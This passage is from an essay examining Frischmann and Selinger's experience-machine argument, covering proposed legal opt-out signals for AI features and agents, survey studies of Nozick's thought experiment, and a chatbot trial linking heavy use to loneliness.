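The same speech contained a more specific proposal by Frischmann and Sebastian Zimmeck, a privacy researcher at Wesleyan University. Companies add generative AI to word processors, video calls and search engines through automatic updates, often without asking. Frischmann and Zimmeck want people to be able to refuse these additions by sending a standard signal, and they want states to make the signal legally enforceable.

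Their model is Global Privacy Control, or GPC. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a one-bit signal that a browser sends to every site it contacts, telling the site not to sell or share the user's personal data. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, lacked legal force even though every major browser adopted it, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking. GPC has legal force in several states. California's 2022 settlement with the retailer Sephora established that ignoring the signal violates the state's privacy law, and browsers there must offer it from 2027. Yet Rijo reports that a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites found that Google ignored the signal in 86 percent of cases.

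In February, Frischmann said that the AI signal was "in the works" and that people always told him it would never pass politically. In October, he and Zimmeck joined five others in a broader proposal for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Their paper, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026), would forbid companies to integrate an agent into a user's software without genuine consent, and it specifically rejects switching on AI features during an update. An agent could run in the background only if the user had chosen that. Users could require it to leave after finishing its task, or to ask before taking steps such as buying a nonrefundable ticket.

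The consent rule that Kochar and colleagues propose for integrating agents goes further than the February proposal. It treats silence as refusal, whereas the opt-out principle behind GPC lets companies track people until they object, as *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) explains.

Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes to show how such preferences could work. In one, a user lets a productivity assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool for sending email and another for tracking behavior. The new control keeps both tools off until the user approves them, whereas without it they can run immediately, as if the original consent covered them.

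Current products offer much less. Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation for 30 AI products from 18 companies and found that only 6 let users refuse human review of their data. The two main standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another have no field for privacy preferences, so the prototypes had to put them in a general-purpose field. Rijo (2026) points out in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* that nothing in the proposal obliges companies to adopt it.

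### Opting out of a world without a plug

A signal that companies had to obey would restore a limited version of Nozick's choice about whether to plug in, because people could again refuse. Many might not use it, though. Most people do not exercise their existing legal right to opt out of data collection, and those who try often find the process difficult, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* in Communications of the ACM. A rule that treats silence as refusal would avoid that problem, but others would remain.

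One problem is checking that companies comply with users' settings. Kochar and colleagues note that users can inspect an agent on their own machine but have to trust the company when an agent in the cloud makes a purchase overnight. A deeper problem is that a system can honor every setting and still undermine a person's autonomy by giving leading or suggestive answers. Kochar and colleagues leave that harm outside their scope. Their controls therefore do more to protect the freedom to be off than freedom from engineered determinism, because an agent that a user has chosen to use can still shape what the user wants.

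Other people's choices also limit what a person can refuse. Someone who keeps AI out of her own word processor may still get AI-written letters from her bank or work for an employer that requires the software. One person's refusal barely changes the techno-social dilemma, just as one herder who holds back his sheep cannot save a common pasture.

Still, many refusals together could help people who have not made any choice. If the law requires companies to respect the signal, they have to keep versions of their products that work without AI, and children who grow up later could choose those versions. This is a practical way to pass on the freedom to be off, but only for products that can work with or without AI. A city that covers its streets with sensors cannot easily switch them off for one pedestrian, so residents who object have to persuade the city not to install them or to remove them.

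## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Both sides of the argument over the experience machine rely on claims about what people want. Frischmann and Selinger believe that most people would refuse to enter Nozick's machine, largely because they value free will. Hedonists suspect that people refuse out of habit, fear or confusion. Since 2010 several philosophers have put versions of the choice to students and online volunteers, and the results raise problems for both sides.

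### Reasons to distrust a refusal

Hedonism could be true even if everyone refused the tank. Most people value money, but that doesn't make money good in itself. The philosopher Lorenzo Buscicchi, who surveyed the debate for the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, therefore treats Nozick's argument as an inference to the best explanation. The best explanation of why people turn down a lifetime of bliss may be that contact with reality is good for them, and a hedonist has to offer a better one.

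The economist Richard Layard and the philosopher Joseph Mendola object that the story is wildly unrealistic and that its strange gadgetry plays on people's fear of the unfamiliar. Frischmann and Selinger reply that this may have been a fair complaint a few decades ago, but that technology and culture have since made the scenario familiar enough to think about. Familiarity can also skew people's answers, because many now know the idea from the film *The Matrix*, in which hostile machines have enslaved humanity, and may be refusing slavery rather than simulated bliss.

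The philosopher Roger Crisp, a hedonist, asks readers to compare two lives that feel the same. In one, a person writes a great novel and makes important scientific discoveries. In the other, the person is in a machine and only seems to do these things. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the person living them, and Crisp admits that most people recoil from this. He suggests that their belief in the value of accomplishment may be "a kind of collective bad faith" inherited from the unreflective practices of distant ancestors. Frischmann and Selinger answer only that he may have it backwards. Crisp would need to explain why those practices led to false beliefs about accomplishment but not about pleasure.

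De Lazari-Radek and Singer have a more specific explanation. The real scientist's discoveries help other people, so readers may prefer that life because it is morally better, even if it is no better for the scientist.

### The coin flip

Frischmann and Selinger build their own test from a similar pair of lives. A woman named Jane can live on the machine or off it, and her life will feel identical either way. A hedonist has to say both lives are equally good for her, so Jane should be willing to decide by flipping a coin. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that most people would refuse to flip and stay off the machine.

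Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested a close variant of this case on 81 people recruited online. They read about a stranger named Boris who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with half of his most enjoyable experiences in each. Boris had to choose one or the other for the rest of his life. His life would be equally long and happy either way, and he would forget having chosen. Seventy-three people said he should choose reality. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

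Rowland did not let people answer that the choice made no difference, which Buscicchi considers a serious flaw. But Rowland asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. Frischmann and Selinger are probably right that few people would flip the coin.

A hedonist can still explain this result. In these cases, people can choose reality without giving up any pleasure, which Buscicchi calls the "freebie problem." Someone who is 95 percent sure that only pleasure matters should pick the real life, because it is just as pleasant and has a 5 percent chance of being better in some other way. Refusing the coin flip therefore shows only that a person isn't completely certain of hedonism. Nozick's original question is a harder test, because people have to give up bliss to stay in reality.

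The coin flip also doesn't isolate free will, since a real life contains real friends and achievements too. Most of Rowland's participants said that reality matters in itself. That is a problem for Frischmann and Selinger, because their n.0 machine leaves people in the real world. A person might refuse the tank because they value reality, yet have no objection to the n.0 world.

### The wager on free will

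Frischmann and Selinger think people who refuse the coin flip are making a pragmatic wager. They don't claim that people know they have free will. If free will is real, plugging in would destroy it and replace it with an engineered illusion. If it isn't, people who stay out lose nothing, since the two lives are equally happy.

The wager becomes less attractive when choosing freedom means giving up happiness. In the earlier example, the best free world gave people an average happiness of 8 out of 10 and the machine gave them 10. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that free will is real would have to value it at more than 4 points of happiness to justify giving up 2. If the chance were only 10 percent, free will would have to be worth more than 20 points, twice the whole scale. Frischmann and Selinger can reply that the value of free will can't be converted into points of happiness,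 but then their argument depends on the value they place on free will, and the wager adds little.

Frischmann and Selinger also reverse the scenario, as the legal scholar Adam Kolber had done in 1994. You learn that you have been living on a machine, and you can now unplug and lead an identical life in reality. They say most people would stay plugged in. Hedonists attribute such a choice to status quo bias, but Frischmann and Selinger again attribute it to the wager. People already believe they have free will, and without strong proof to the contrary they stick with the life they know.

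Frischmann and Selinger admit that people who reason this way are rejecting part of the story. But someone who accepted the story would know that their present life was engineered, and the wager would favor unplugging. So the wager can explain why people stay only if they don't believe what they have been told.

### What people chose

Frischmann and Selinger cite a 2010 paper by the philosopher Felipe De Brigard to support their claim that most people would stay plugged in. De Brigard asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole lives had been a simulation, then asked whether they wanted to return to reality. He told some students nothing about their real lives, some that they were in reality in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were in reality multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

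The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 percent of the students who were told nothing about their life outside chose to return to reality, compared with 13 percent of those bound for prison and 50 percent of those bound for Monaco. In a fourth version, De Brigard told students that their life outside was nothing like the one they had known, and 59 percent stayed. None of the four versions offered an identical life, so the paper doesn't support Frischmann and Selinger's claim about one. Buscicchi gives the 13 percent figure as the result for the reversed scenario in general, but it comes from the prison group alone.

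The groups also had only about 24 students each, so one student could shift the result by four percentage points. The gap between the 54 percent who chose an unknown reality and the 50 percent who chose Monaco amounts to one student.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to measure how much distractions affect people's answers. When first-year marketing and philosophy students read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 of 79 preferred reality. About a third of those who refused to plug in had ignored the rules of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Others disliked the idea of coming out every two years. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 percent of the professional philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the scenario in similar ways, compared with 39 percent of laypeople.

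Weijers then changed the scenario in stages. Removing distracting details raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking the students what a stranger should do, instead of what they would do themselves, added 12 more. Finally, Weijers made the stranger someone who had already spent half his life in a machine, so that neither choice was the status quo, and this added another 12. Status quo bias in the strict sense therefore accounted for less than a third of the total change.

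Another possible explanation is that people stay where their friends are. De Brigard's students would have had to leave everyone they knew, even if they were going to Monaco. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested this idea on Americans recruited online. One group considered a machine that offered a better life than reality. Another considered the same machine but was told that all their family and friends had already entered their own.

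| Study | Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Already plugged in, real life unknown | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already plugged in, real life in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already plugged in, rich artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's tank | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Stranger who has lived half in, half out, and was happier in | 77 | 55% |
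| Rowland | Stranger who would be equally happy in or out | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Machine with a better life than reality | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, after family and friends have plugged in | 101 | 68% |

Rowland's explanation fits these numbers better than a simple appeal to status quo bias or the claim that most people put reality above everything else. He holds that many people think reality is good for them but that enough pleasure can outweigh it. They choose reality when they lose nothing by it, and many give it up to escape from prison. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly reads the answers as trade-offs between the good and bad points of each life, rather than judgments about what is valuable. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, however, still treats status quo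 bias, along with aversion to risk, as a challenge to Nozick's reading.

Weijers's surveys also offer a rough test of how much free will matters to people's choices about the machine. In 2011, the students read that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 60 percent of them chose the machine for the stranger who had lived half his life there. In the 2012 survey, other students read that people in the machine only felt as if they made such decisions, and 55 percent chose it. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. If free will were the main reason for refusing the machine, losing it should have put off many more people.

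Two other experiments come closer to the n.0 world. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 percent of people accepted a version of Nozick's machine, while 53 percent accepted a pill in its place. Buscicchi objects that the pill presents a different choice because it changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. But that difference also makes the pill more like the n.0 machine than the tank is. Participants decided only whether to take the pill themselves, however.

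K. Inglis (2021) asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives a constant high, like heroin, with no simulated life. Only 5.3 percent thought this was a good future that people should try to bring about. The others may have been rejecting the emptiness of that life, but life in the n.0 world would not be empty. None of these experiments asked about a world in which everyone leads a real and varied life but a system decides what they want.

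### Preferences that the machine would make

Answers to Nozick's question may also change over time. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, quotes a teacher who was surprised that all but one student in a class were eager to enter the machine for life. One class proves very little, but if people who grow up with smart technology do become more willing to plug in, hedonists can say these people have lost a prejudice, while Frischmann and Selinger can say the technology has conditioned them. More surveys would not settle which description is right.

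Frischmann and Selinger draw on the economist Amartya Sen to explain why contentment isn't enough. Sen argued that a very poor woman with few opportunities may be happy because she has adapted to her situation. Her happiness is no reason for society to stop fighting poverty or to neglect her children's prospects.

A hedonist can agree with Sen about reducing poverty, since it would probably make the woman happier and would almost certainly spare her children some suffering. The two sides disagree only if more education and more choices would add nothing to her happiness. In that case, Sen would still think she lacked something important, and the hedonist would not. Every resident of the n.0 world is in the same position, because nobody there could be any happier. Anyone who thinks the woman still lacks something has a reason to reject the machine, but a convinced hedonist will not accept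 the example as proof.

Frischmann and Selinger's use of Sen creates a difficulty for their case. They repeatedly appeal to what most people would choose, and they strongly suspect that few would build the n.0 world after thinking about it. Yet they also say that a majority in favor would not justify building it, partly because people's preferences depend on the environment they grew up in. They therefore count people's refusal as evidence of what matters but discount their acceptance because it might be a result of engineering.

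Part of this asymmetry is reasonable. A majority that builds the machine puts everyone else in it too, which is a good reason to deny the majority permission to build. But that doesn't justify trusting people's judgment about free will when they refuse the machine and distrusting it when they accept.

The same doubt applies to today's resistance to the machine, since Frischmann and Selinger accept that this resistance was engineered by earlier generations. They reply only that this doesn't undermine their questions or make them easier to answer. They are right that the origin of a belief doesn't make it false, since children learn arithmetic from teachers and it is still true. But people whom technology has taught to welcome the machine can make the same defense.

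To tell the two cases apart, Frischmann and Selinger need a test that applies equally to both. The most promising test is whether people's upbringing left them able to hear arguments against their beliefs and change their minds. The present world meets this test at least sometimes, since arguments helped turn Singer from a preference utilitarian into a hedonist. A resident of the n.0 world could change from a hedonist into a preference utilitarian only if the system allowed it.

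This gives some reason to trust people's current preferences more than the ones they would have in the machine. But if most people came to favor the machine after a long and open debate, Frischmann and Selinger could not dismiss that view as the result of conditioning. The case against building the machine would then have to rest on the claims of the minority and of later generations.

### A metaphor or a forecast

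In the introduction to their book, Frischmann and Selinger call the machine a metaphor and say they are not claiming that anyone will build an actual version. They think people and technology affect each other in ways too complicated to reduce to a simple chain of causes. But they write that current trends point toward the possibility of such machines, and cite reports on the "Internet of Things" from the White House and the Pew Research Center. In the later chapter, they hope their imagined world is wildly unrealistic, but say there are reasons to believe society is "headed in that direction".

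These statements are compatible if Frischmann and Selinger are predicting the direction of change rather than its endpoint. They say that people will probably never become fully predictable and programmable, but they worry about what people might lose as they move closer to that state. A prediction about direction still needs evidence, though, and the n.0 world combines several changes that need not happen together. Sensors could cover the planet without making people easier to program, and even if people did become easier to program, they might not become any happier.

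The book's reception reflects this uncertainty. In the foreword, the writer Nicholas Carr calls the book judicious and balanced and denies that it is an "alarmist screed". Donald Clark (2020) disagrees in *Re-engineering Humanity by Brett Frischmann and Evan Seliger*, a review on his blog. He thinks Frischmann and Selinger largely ignore the benefits of technology and blame Taylor's methods for too much. He calls the experience machine a fine thought experiment but doubts that it does more in the book than bolster their dystopian vision. Even so, he finds their case detailed and well argued.

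Clark's complaint is fair where Frischmann and Selinger use the machine to describe present trends, because an imaginary world can't be evidence about the real one. It is less fair as a response to their question of whether such a world would be good, because the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone is building it.

Clark also says that few people would get upset about the privacy of fitness trackers or of children monitored at school. Frischmann and Selinger could answer that this calm is the complacency they fear, and that it shows surveillance has changed how people think. But if they also count protest as evidence that surveillance is harmful, nothing the public does could count against their theory, so they need independent evidence of what the technology does to people.

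### Satisfaction or attention

The case for calling today's smart systems an early version of the machine also depends on whether they make people happy. Frischmann and Selinger's examples suggest that they don't. In their introduction, advertisements for a pair of shoes follow a shopper around the internet until the shopper's willpower gives out. People check their phones in company because they can't help it, and mobile games ration rewards to bring players back at times the programmers choose. Frischmann and Selinger call cheap bliss addictive and compare it to potato chips, but people can keep eating chips long after they stop getting much pleasure from them.

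Frischmann and Selinger also ask readers to imagine that an evil monarch who hates technology bans everything made by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. They expect readers to dread this. Such dread shows how much people depend on these companies, but not that the companies have made them happier. Half of De Brigard's students, after all, would not leave a simulation for a millionaire's life in Monaco.

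A better test is to follow people while they use a technology. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people used a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At first the voice versions seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot, but this advantage shrank among people who used them heavily. Across all groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialize less with other people.

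The trial can't show that chatbots made these people lonely. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have talked to it more, and no comparison group went without one. But the trial does show why time spent is a poor measure of happiness, because a company that judged its chatbot by daily use would have rated it most successful with some of its loneliest customers.
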